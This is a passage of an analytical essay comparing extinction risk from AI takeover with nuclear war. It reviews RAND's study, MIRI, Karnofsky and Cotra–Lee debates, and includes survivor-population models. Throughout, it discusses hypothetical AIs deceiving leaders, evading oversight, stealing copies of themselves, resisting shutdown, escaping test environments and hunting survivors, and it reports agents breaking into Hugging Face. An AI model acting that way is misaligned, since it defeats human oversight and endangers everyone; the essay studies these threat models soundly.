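Some weapons might also remain. The largest war in the study by Xia and colleagues uses 4,400 warheads, about a third of the 12,512 that existed in 2023. The victors, if there were any, could fire more. Even if every warhead had been used or dismantled, people would still know the physics needed to build new ones. Anders and Schell both saw that people cannot get rid of this knowledge, and Schell added that the only sure way to remove it would be to remove the people who have it. But people would have to start another nuclear war, and if no warheads remained, they would first have to rebuild enough industry to make them.

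Soot also does not react to what people do. The sky does not darken further when a community finds a way to grow food in the dark, and nothing searches for people who hide in a remote valley. Survivors of a nuclear winter need to last for a limited number of years, and sunlight and harvests begin to return after the worst of them.

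## RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, a US research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy in the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to kill every human being, something a nuclear war probably could not do. The AI would need to keep acting after society had begun to collapse.

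### What the study asked

Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He was a sceptic who worried more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. The team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this.

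They defined extinction strictly, as a "complete wipeout of our species", which excludes the collapse of civilisation and the death of nearly everyone. Lathrop and Moon had already contributed to a survey of six global hazards that RAND (2024) produced for the US government. The survey uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, a narrower definition than Bostrom's or Ord's.

The team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. This made the question easier to study, because people disagree sharply about what goals future AI systems will have, whereas the number of warheads in the world is known. If the team had shown that no AI could succeed, the goals of AI systems would not matter to the risk of extinction. But even if an AI could succeed, the chance that any system ever tries could be negligible, so the study gives no probability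 of extinction.

### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer and colleagues looked at three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in its decisions about using nuclear weapons, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI might gain unauthorised control. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

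This finding combines a judgement about whether AI could start a nuclear war with one about what the war would do. The first judgement may not hold in the future. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the report says that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments bring AI into the chain of decisions.

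The second argument is more durable. Vermeer argues that even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely fail to cause human extinction. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would send up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The climate models discussed above support the same conclusion.

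The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on such dangers, finds this "hardly comforting". Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that the report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and that its only reason for not calling them existential is that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The complaint about how reassuring the study sounds is fair, but the reply does not dispute the finding about extinction.

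### Pathogens, and the arithmetic of survivors

The team was less sure about engineered diseases. They could not determine whether these were a likely extinction risk, and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

Their main reason for doubt is that a very deadly disease can still leave many people alive. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives the world population as 8.3 billion. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave 830,000 survivors.

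| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

Each additional nine divides the number of survivors by ten. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even the death toll in the last row might not mean extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99999999% of people to bring the expected number of survivors below one.

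The share of people killed is also lower than the lethality of the disease unless everyone catches it. In symbols,

survivors = N × (1 − r × f)

where N is the population, r is the share of people whom the disease reaches and f is the share of those who die. If the disease kills everyone it infects but never reaches 1% of the population, 83 million people survive. A hundredfold improvement in lethality, from 99.99% to 99.9999%, would make almost no difference to that number.

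How the survivors were spread out would also matter, as it would after a nuclear war. If one person in 10,000 were resistant, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors and a small town might have one. They would have to find one another before they could start again. An island that had closed its ports in time would keep its families, farms and schools.

Vermeer and colleagues think that an attack with an engineered disease could probably approach 100% lethality, so the obstacle is reaching everyone. People would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would then have to infect these isolated communities or kill them in some other way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call the disease alone a vector risk. It would become part of an agency risk only if something tried to kill the people it missed.

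An AI would first have to get such a weapon made, and experts interviewed by Scripps News disagree about how hard that would be. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking someone into building and releasing one. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to building with Lego without instructions and expects it would more likely fail. The RAND team thought various human actors might plausibly attack with a novel pathogen in the future. If so, making the weapon may be a smaller obstacle than reaching the last survivors.

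### Geoengineering

Malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to do harm, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. According to Vermeer, speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to wherever was still habitable, even to the poles. But some gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Industry could make enough of them to leave no habitable place on Earth.

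The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and adds that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". AI therefore has no obvious special role in the study's clearest route to extinction. A government could in principle attempt the same thing, but anyone who did would have to produce chemicals on a large scale while hiding the purpose and effects from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

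### The four requirements

From the three scenarios, Vermeer and colleagues drew up four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- **The aim.** It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective.
- **Control of physical systems.** It would have to gain control of whatever creates the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- **Human help and concealment.** It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
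- **Independence from people.** It would have to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The requirement of an aim is the most contested. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe does not require hostility, because a system with a badly specified goal can do great harm in pursuing it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out a version of this argument that ends in extinction. In this version, any attempt to write down human values will be imperfect, and a powerful system that pursues the imperfect version to the extreme will disrupt the environment people need to live. People would also object to this, which might give the system a reason to kill them first.

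An AI that killed everyone to stop them interfering would meet RAND's requirement, because it would be trying to cause extinction, even if only as a means to another goal, but an AI that killed everyone as a side effect would not. The RAND team considers accidental extinction implausible in the three scenarios it examined, and its argument is good for those scenarios, since someone would have to deal with the survivors or hide the chemical production. But *Extinction Risks from AI* describes a different kind of side effect, in which an AI disrupts the environment on a large scale for some other purpose, and the RAND study did not examine it.

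AI systems have moved closer to some of the other requirements since the study appeared. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control unless they became much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took information from its database. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have stopped them. The break-in is evidence about AI's ability to get access to computer systems, but it is little evidence about whether an AI could keep a power station running after all its workers had died.

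### Why independence from people matters most

AI runs on hardware that people cool, repair and supply with power. The RAND team writes that if a pandemic killed enough of these people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Suppose an AI meets the other three requirements but still depends on people, and it releases a pathogen that kills 99.99% of them. With nobody to deliver fuel or repair the grid, the data centres would lose power and the AI would stop. The 830,000 survivors would face hunger, disease and the loss of almost everyone they knew, but no AI would be hunting them. They would be in a similar position to survivors of a nuclear winter, and might recover for the same reasons.

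Now suppose the AI can generate its own power and repair its own machines. The same pathogen kills the same number of people, but the AI can then search for the survivors and try another way to kill them. In the formula p = c × g × e, the two cases differ only in e, the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. This is why RAND treats the AI's independence from people as the difference between mass death and extinction.

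Human helpers could not fully make up for an AI's lack of independence. An AI might persuade or force people to maintain its equipment, as the requirement of human help allows, but those people would still be alive. An AI that needed a thousand of them could not reduce humanity below a thousand. To kill everyone, it would need machines that could do the helpers' work for at least as long as it took to kill them and anyone still in hiding.

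People disagree about how soon robots could do this. The RAND team thought an AI would need either human help or widely available, generally capable robots to act in the physical world. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or convince people in the meantime. One commenter on the reply thinks existing drones may already be good enough to spread a disease. Drones would help with the initial attack, but running an economy without people also requires a far wider range of work, including mining, making spare parts and repairing power lines.

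Vermeer's claim that an AI would need all four capabilities seems too strong. It fits pathogens well, because a disease would leave the planet habitable, but geoengineering may be an exception. The gases would keep heating the planet for centuries whether or not the AI was still running. An AI that stopped working when its last engineers died might therefore still kill everyone, unless some people could live in sealed, cooled shelters for as long as the heat lasted. The Sociable's account of this scenario lists three minimum capabilities, and independence from people is not among them.

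### What the method can and cannot rule out

Because the RAND hypothesis is a universal negative, a single convincing scenario would refute it and show that AI is an extinction threat, but no number of failed scenarios could show that AI isn't one. The hypothesis also includes the word "conclusively", so a scenario that might well kill everyone, such as the one with pathogens, does not refute it if the team cannot be sure that it would.

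Scenario analysis is better at finding obstacles. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an extinction claim has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. The RAND study is useful by this standard because it shows, for instance, that being able to design a deadly pathogen is not enough to establish what would happen to people on a closed island. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims about extinction have to be falsifiable, and the study at least lists specific requirements that people can check.

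But Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that people can infer little about overall risk from blocking one pathway until someone has examined the alternatives. The Existential Risk Observatory raises this objection to RAND's study, which gave no reason why a future AI would use only three known methods. It also argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later, if at all. A commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic should be able to name one that RAND had missed. The commenter is right that nobody can assess an undescribed method, but that is a reason to treat its probability as unknown rather than zero.

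Because the study examines only three methods, its general conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about is less secure than its finding on geoengineering. The general conclusion assumes that the three methods include the easiest one. If the geoengineering scenario could kill everyone, that would be true however many other methods there are.

Limiting the study to existing means has a similar effect. Vermeer's argument about warheads takes the present stockpile as given. But in the geoengineering scenario, the team imagines an AI that secretly directs a large part of the chemical industry. An AI with that much control might not be limited to existing weapons.

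Vermeer and colleagues also looked at the methods mostly one at a time, though they acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine them. If three independent attacks each killed 99% of the people still alive, they would reduce 8.3 billion people to 83 million, then 830,000, then 8,300. But the attacks would not be independent, because people who survived the first would tend to be remote and well supplied, and so more likely to survive the next. An agent could overcome some of this advantage by choosing each method to target the remaining survivors. The researchers add that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow even if the attacks did not kill everyone.

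In 2026 Vermeer called predictions of extinction from AI "prophecies", because each depends on "critical untestable assumptions". The Los Angeles Times column that quotes him goes further, concluding that AI is not about to wipe out humankind and saying that all three of RAND's scenarios require human action. The study supports a narrower claim, that some "actor", which could be an AI, would have to seek extinction and overcome great obstacles. Some of the study's own conclusions also depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet, such as how long an AI could hide its actions.

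### Whether to pause AI

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He thinks a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, and that they should not give up those benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe".

The scenarios do not establish this. Someone who values the benefits of AI highly might accept a delay if the chance of extinction were 5% but refuse one if it were one in a billion. The study does not indicate which figure is closer to the truth, and Vermeer doubts that such forecasts are much use for policy. The argument is also stronger against a permanent ban, which would forgo the benefits, than against a pause, which would postpone them. A later RAND report, as described in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, favours making sure new systems are safe before anyone builds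 or widely releases them.

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make a global catastrophe less likely whether a person or an AI caused it, so even someone who thinks extinction from AI is far-fetched has good reason to adopt them. They would do much less to protect survivors from an AI that no longer needed people to keep it running.

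## An AI takeover that continues after the first blow

An AI that took control of the world could keep killing people, or destroying what they live on, long after its first attack. Survivors might therefore not see conditions slowly improve, as they would after a nuclear war. This is a good reason to think people would find it harder to recover from a takeover than from a nuclear war, but it depends on several assumptions all being true. The most doubtful, at least for the next few years, is that an AI could keep itself running without people.

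### The argument in five premises

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms control official at the White House, called this outcome "global human annihilation" in an endorsement that appears in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*.

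Yudkowsky means annihilation in the strict sense. In a March 2023 TIME article, he wrote that he expected all biological life to die along with every human being, which would leave nothing that could restore the species. He argued that humanity would not learn from its mistake and try again "because we are all gone".

One can expect less than this and still think that nobody would recover. Suppose the first attack leaves survivors. They would have no prospect of recovery if all of the following were true:

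1. An AI, or a group of AIs acting together, gains control of the world.
2. It can maintain itself without people.
3. It has a reason to remove the survivors or to use up what they live on.
4. It can reach them.
5. Nothing else is able to stop it.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance that all five are true. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to this calculation. In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same place. They are right that the improbability of any one story is weak evidence against the outcome, since each premise could come true in many ways. But every story in which survivors die out because the AI is still there must include some version of all five premises.

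### Control first, killing later

RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that this is the wrong place to start, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The Observatory concludes that gaining control would be much easier for an AI than killing everyone, and that once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could, for instance, order some people to kill others, or have a few people build a weapon under a false pretext.

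Annihilation in the military sense would come first, and annihilation in the strict sense might follow. Later events in the Netherlands support part of this. Few people died in the surrender, but it let the Germans deport and murder about 100,000 Dutch Jews, most of the country's Jewish population. It also gave the occupiers a working country. An AI that took over in the same way would have people to run its power stations while it built machines to replace the workers, so it would not need robots on the first day.

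An AI might not have to be superintelligent to do this. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers AI that can do roughly what a person can do from a computer. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, or roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more servers and recruit human allies. They would need at least one base that people could not shut down, and Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property would be enough. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs coordinate and are trying to overthrow humanity. By "defeat" he means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so humanity could be completely defeated without going extinct.

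MIRI expects a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat an 11th-century one. MIRI's *The Problem* compares a superintelligence, at minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do and so fit almost 200 years of thought into every week. MIRI grants that experiments and construction would not speed up as much.

Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and answers that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable gets past its guardrails, steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic from a biolab. Kraus points out that people could put obstacles in the way of each step, such as better security at AI companies and laboratories, or cheap AI models that read everything a more capable one writes. Sable's ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis,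 a famous problem about prime numbers, is little evidence that an AI could seize a power grid and hold it.

### Pursuit and industrial growth

An AI in control might kill the remaining people deliberately, or it might kill them by accident as its industry grew.

An AI might pursue survivors because they could become dangerous again. MIRI argues that, if nothing else, they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky writes that nobody could stay safe by hiding in the woods. He asks readers to imagine armies of flying drones that search everywhere, though he expects a superintelligence to have more dangerous technologies.

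The other possibility is that the AI kills the survivors without being hostile to them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article by the educational website AISafety.info, accepts that a nuclear war would leave many people alive and that an AI might not bother with remote communities. But it argues that an AI with uncontested control would act like a technological civilisation and stop growing only when it ran short of matter and energy. The AI might cover the land with factories and power plants, capture the sunlight, or heat the planet until nothing could live there.

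A rough calculation shows how heat could become a problem. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. An industry that began at today's size and doubled every year would give off as much heat as the absorbed sunlight in under thirteen years. To radiate twice as much heat, the planet would have to be about 19% hotter in absolute temperature, which would raise the average at the surface from 15 °C to almost 70 °C. Three years before that point, the warming would already be about 9 °C. (This ignores the effects of clouds, ice and water vapour. It also assumes that the energy comes from something like nuclear fusion, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. They would take up farmland instead.)

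MIRI thinks the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months. For that to happen, by the same arithmetic, an industry as large as today's would have to double every week or two. No factory can double that fast, but bacteria double much faster, and MIRI has in mind machinery that copies itself. If each doubling took longer, survivors would have years or decades.

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, hunting down survivors is an agency risk, while death from waste heat would be more like a habitat risk. A well-hidden shelter might protect people from drones, but it would not stop the planet from overheating. However, overheating the Earth would require an economy that kept growing without people, while an AI could search for survivors with a limited stock of machines.

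### How survivors would fare

A simple model shows how much difference a continuing threat could make. All the numbers are illustrative.

A one-time catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave 830,000 survivors. If their numbers doubled every 50 years, the population would return to 8.3 billion after a little over thirteen doublings, or about 660 years.

Now suppose that the same 830,000 people live in 1,000 hidden groups, that an AI is looking for them, and that each group has a 5% chance every year of being found and killed. If nobody founds new groups, the expected number left after t years is

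N(t) = 1,000 × 0.95ᵗ

After 100 years about 6 groups remain, and after 135 years the expected number is below one. But if the search stops after 10 years, about 600 groups remain, with half a million people in total. Their population could reach 8.3 billion about 710 years after the catastrophe, only 50 years later than if nobody had hunted them. A decade of pursuit, though terrible for the people who lived through it, would hardly affect whether the species recovers.

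The result also depends on how easily the AI finds people and how quickly they spread. If each group founds new ones at a yearly rate f and the AI finds a fraction d of the groups each year, then

N(t) = 1,000 × (1 + f − d)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of discovery | Groups left after 10 years | Groups left after 100 years | After 100 years, if undiscovered groups would double in number every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
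| 1% | 904 | 366 | 1,485 |
| 5% | 599 | 6 | 25 |
| 20% | 107 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling every 50 years means f is about 1.4% a year. At a discovery rate of 1% a year, the number of groups would grow even though the threat never ends, and humanity would return to 8.3 billion people in about 2,300 years. At 5% a year, the groups would have to double every 14 years just to keep their number steady. Human populations have never grown that fast for long, though groups could also increase in number by splitting into smaller ones.

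The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a real search would find the easy targets first. Suppose 900 of the groups have a 10% chance of being found each year and the other 100, in deep shelters, have a 0.1% chance. After a century about 90 groups would be left, nearly all of them in the shelters. If all 1,000 groups had the average chance of about 9% a year, almost certainly none would be left. The model is too optimistic in treating each discovery as independent, because an AI that invented a better sensor, or captured one person who knew where others were hiding, might find many groups at once.

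### Whether an AI could maintain itself

How long the threat lasts depends mainly on whether the AI can keep going without people. RAND listed this independence among its four requirements for extinction. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined it more exactly in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

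The AIs would need robots to maintain power stations and data centres just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Cotra writes that AIs clearly cannot do this today. She also points out that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us".

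An AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon stop running, and any survivors would be in much the same position as after a nuclear war. But an AI could attack before it had a working chip factory and keep running, if it had enough spare chips, solar panels and robots to last until it could build one. With most people dead, it would have nearly all the remaining electricity to itself, and its robots could strip cars and factories for parts. However, machines made from scrap would probably be less reliable than the ones that built them, and chip factories depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. If the AI had enough chips for ten years and never learned to make more, the search in the example would end with about 600 groups still alive.

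Experts disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), she debates this with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

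They disagree mainly about what limits robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra believes these are not very useful mainly because the AI that controls them is not good enough. If so, better software could make them useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate. A human hand has many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little use. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects that making the hundred million or billion robots that could replace people will take another 10 to 20 years. He recalls visiting a company six years earlier whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still haven't spread that widely.

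Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. She adds that AIs might skip humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

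Lee's examples are good evidence of how slowly companies put robots to work, but weaker evidence about an AI that already controlled the world, because it would not need permits, customers or a profit. It would still have to make motors that last, and nobody can say how long that would take.

The number of people an AI still needs may matter more than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. Lee thinks a similar number would be needed even if an AI made all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. An AI that depended on ten million workers could still let the other 8.29 billion people die. The workers and their descendants would not have recovered, because the AI would still control them.

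A patient AI would wait until it no longer needed anyone. It might act sooner if it expected people to shut it down or a rival to overtake it, but it would then risk losing its power supply. An AI that did not care about its own survival, perhaps because a person had built it to kill, would not have that reason to wait. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other computer systems. These incidents show that some agents can get past digital barriers, but not that they could keep running while people tried hard to remove them, let alone with no one to maintain their hardware.

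### Whether the survivors would be worth pursuing

Some forecasters expect an AI to leave remote communities alone. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, they reason that such people would pose no threat, at least "as long as they didn’t start rebuilding human civilization".

A takeover might be impossible to recover from even if it never led to extinction. An AI that tolerated villages but destroyed anything larger would only have to watch for cities, radio signals and factories, rather than find every group of people. People might live like this for thousands of years without ever recovering, an outcome that Bostrom would class as permanent stagnation.

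The AI would also spot recovering survivors more easily. Commercial satellites already photograph almost all of the Earth's land every day. Survivors who farm have to clear fields, which show up in these pictures, and hiding underground is safe only until stores run out. If one drone could survey 100 square kilometres a day, 10,000 drones could cover the Earth's land in about five months. They would miss people in caves, in submarines and under thick forest. But the survivors could not multiply without coming out, so the discovery rate in the example would probably rise as they recovered.

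Whether an AI would hunt down the last villages depends on its goals. MIRI thinks that a superintelligence with an easy way to permanently eliminate all possible rivals would probably take it. An AI with the industry of a whole planet could build a few thousand drones with almost none of its resources. The benefit might also be tiny, since a village without electricity is very far from building a superintelligence. MIRI also says that nobody can predict in detail what such an AI would do, so it is hard to be confident either way.

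The argument from industrial growth avoids this uncertainty, because the AI would not have to think about the survivors at all. MIRI compares them to crabgrass on a construction site. But the argument assumes that the AI would keep expanding on Earth until people could no longer live there. Space has more sunlight and minerals, so the AI might do most of its building there, though perhaps only after it had used up the Earth. AISafety.info accepts that people might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly, and an AI might spare them for other reasons too.

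### Rivals and partial defeats

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares building a safe superintelligence to France's defence against Germany. France spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, but in 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes forest instead. France could not go back to 1929 and build its defences again. Similarly, he argues, nobody could correct a fatal mistake in a superintelligence that had already killed everyone.

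The comparison works for his point about correcting mistakes, but it also suggests that defeat can be reversed, as does the Observatory's example of Rotterdam. France was free again by the end of 1944 and the Netherlands in 1945, because Germany had enemies that it had not defeated. People under an AI's control would similarly need the AI to have undefeated enemies.

Other AIs are the obvious candidates to stop a takeover. Kraus notes that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could be billions of highly capable AI agents as well as billions of people, and that many of them might not want a single agent to take over. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligent AIs would make a deal with one another. He expects the deal to be close to Pareto-optimal, meaning that no party could do better without another doing worse. If two AIs that didn't care about people divided up the solar system's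 sunlight but left some for the Earth, both could do better by sharing out that part too. On this view, neither would protect humanity, however much they distrusted each other. Karnofsky similarly argues that if AIs coordinate against people, what matters is their combined numbers and resources compared with humanity's.

This reply holds only if none of the powerful AIs cares about people. An AI that did would bargain for sunlight to be left for the Earth. Yudkowsky states this condition when he says his argument is about a world in which nobody knows how to align any superintelligence, meaning how to give it the goals its makers intend. Kraus thinks that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky believes, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent most AIs from colluding. So their disagreement about rivals is largely a disagreement about alignment. Even a friendly AI might not save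 everyone, since people could die in a war between AIs, as civilians do in wars between states.

A takeover might also stop partway. An AI might gain control of only some countries, or people might cut the power to most of its data centres after it had killed billions. Survivors would then have a real chance to rebuild. Rebuilding would be less safe than after a nuclear war, when the soot settles and does not return, because a copy of the AI might remain on any large enough computer. People would have to decide which machines to risk switching on again. Better security and monitoring before an attack would make people more likely to stop the AI partway, even if these measures failed to prevent the attack.

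### Ranking AI above nuclear war

In his TIME article, Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which companies use to create their most powerful AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster in an airstrike. He also wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction from AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange to stop the training runs.

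Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. He denied this in a note two days after his own article appeared. He meant that a coalition should destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to respond with nuclear ones, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. His denial fits the wording of his article. However, a policy can raise the risk of nuclear war whichever side would fire first.

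The trade-off can be put in symbols. Suppose a policy raises the probability of nuclear war by x and lowers the probability of extinction from AI by y, and that a nuclear war is n times as bad as extinction, where n is less than one. The policy is worth the risk, leaving aside its other costs, if

y > n × x

The persistence argument affects the choice of n. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, about 80% of people die, so someone who counts only the people alive today might set n at 0.8. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, and who thinks the survivors of a nuclear war would have a 90% chance of recovering, might set it nearer 0.1. If an AI takeover were as easy to recover from as a nuclear war, this reason for ranking AI so far above nuclear war would no longer apply.

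The probability of extinction from AI matters just as much. MIRI's research leaders put it above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. If the risk is 90%, a treaty that halves it would lower it by 45 percentage points. With n at 0.8, that would justify raising the risk of nuclear war by up to 56 points. If the risk is 2%, halving it would justify an increase of little more than one point. A person could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about persistence and still reject his policy because they think AI is much less likely to cause extinction.

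Others object that the policy would not work. If China demanded that the United States close its leading AI companies or see their data centres bombed, the United States would almost certainly refuse, and China would probably respond the same way to an American threat. An ultimatum between nuclear powers might then lead to war without stopping any training runs, in which case x in the formula would be large and y close to zero.

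Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent for attacking a country that had not signed an agreement. A reader commenting on a repost of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The reader knew of no treaty that permits force against a country outside it, except in response to an attack. Yudkowsky agreed that his proposal was extraordinary and did not expect governments to adopt it, but he argued that a ban that every country had to join voluntarily would be impossible.

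His position in 2026 is much the same, with more emphasis on law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that governments should gather the specialised chips used for large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks other countries should first warn it and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He calls the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs since the Second World War and sees no need to break it. He also rejects violence by individuals, because he thinks it would not stop AI development and would damage efforts to win a ban.

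MIRI has turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to postpone superintelligence until people have found ways to make it safe, which might take decades. It also covers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, so it does not rely on the near-certainty of disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. According to the summary of *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the treaty proposal that Aaron Scher of MIRI presented in August 2025 included sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible penalties for violators. Abecassis, also of MIRI, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

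The treaty's wording is milder than the article in TIME. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty's first article is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbids members to develop superintelligence, but requires them only to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to enforce the ban on countries that have not signed. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* adds a process for settling disputes, meant to minimise "Protective Actions". A member could therefore stay out of an attack on a data centre in a country that had not signed, but could not impede one that counted as reasonable. If that country had nuclear weapons, the coalition would still be taking the risk that Yudkowsky described in 2023.

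## An AI takeover that leaves people alive

An AI could take permanent control of the world and leave some people, or nearly everyone, alive. Humanity would not be extinct, but the AI might have annihilated it in the military sense by destroying its power to resist. The takeover could also be an existential catastrophe, which covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People who agree that humanity could never recover from a takeover still disagree about how many would survive it.

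### How many people a takeover might kill

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to put numbers on this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. His guess is that about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and that there is a 25% chance that the takeover would kill everyone within 300 years. He considers three causes of death:

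- An AI might kill people during the takeover because this makes it easier to win or to stay in power. He expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
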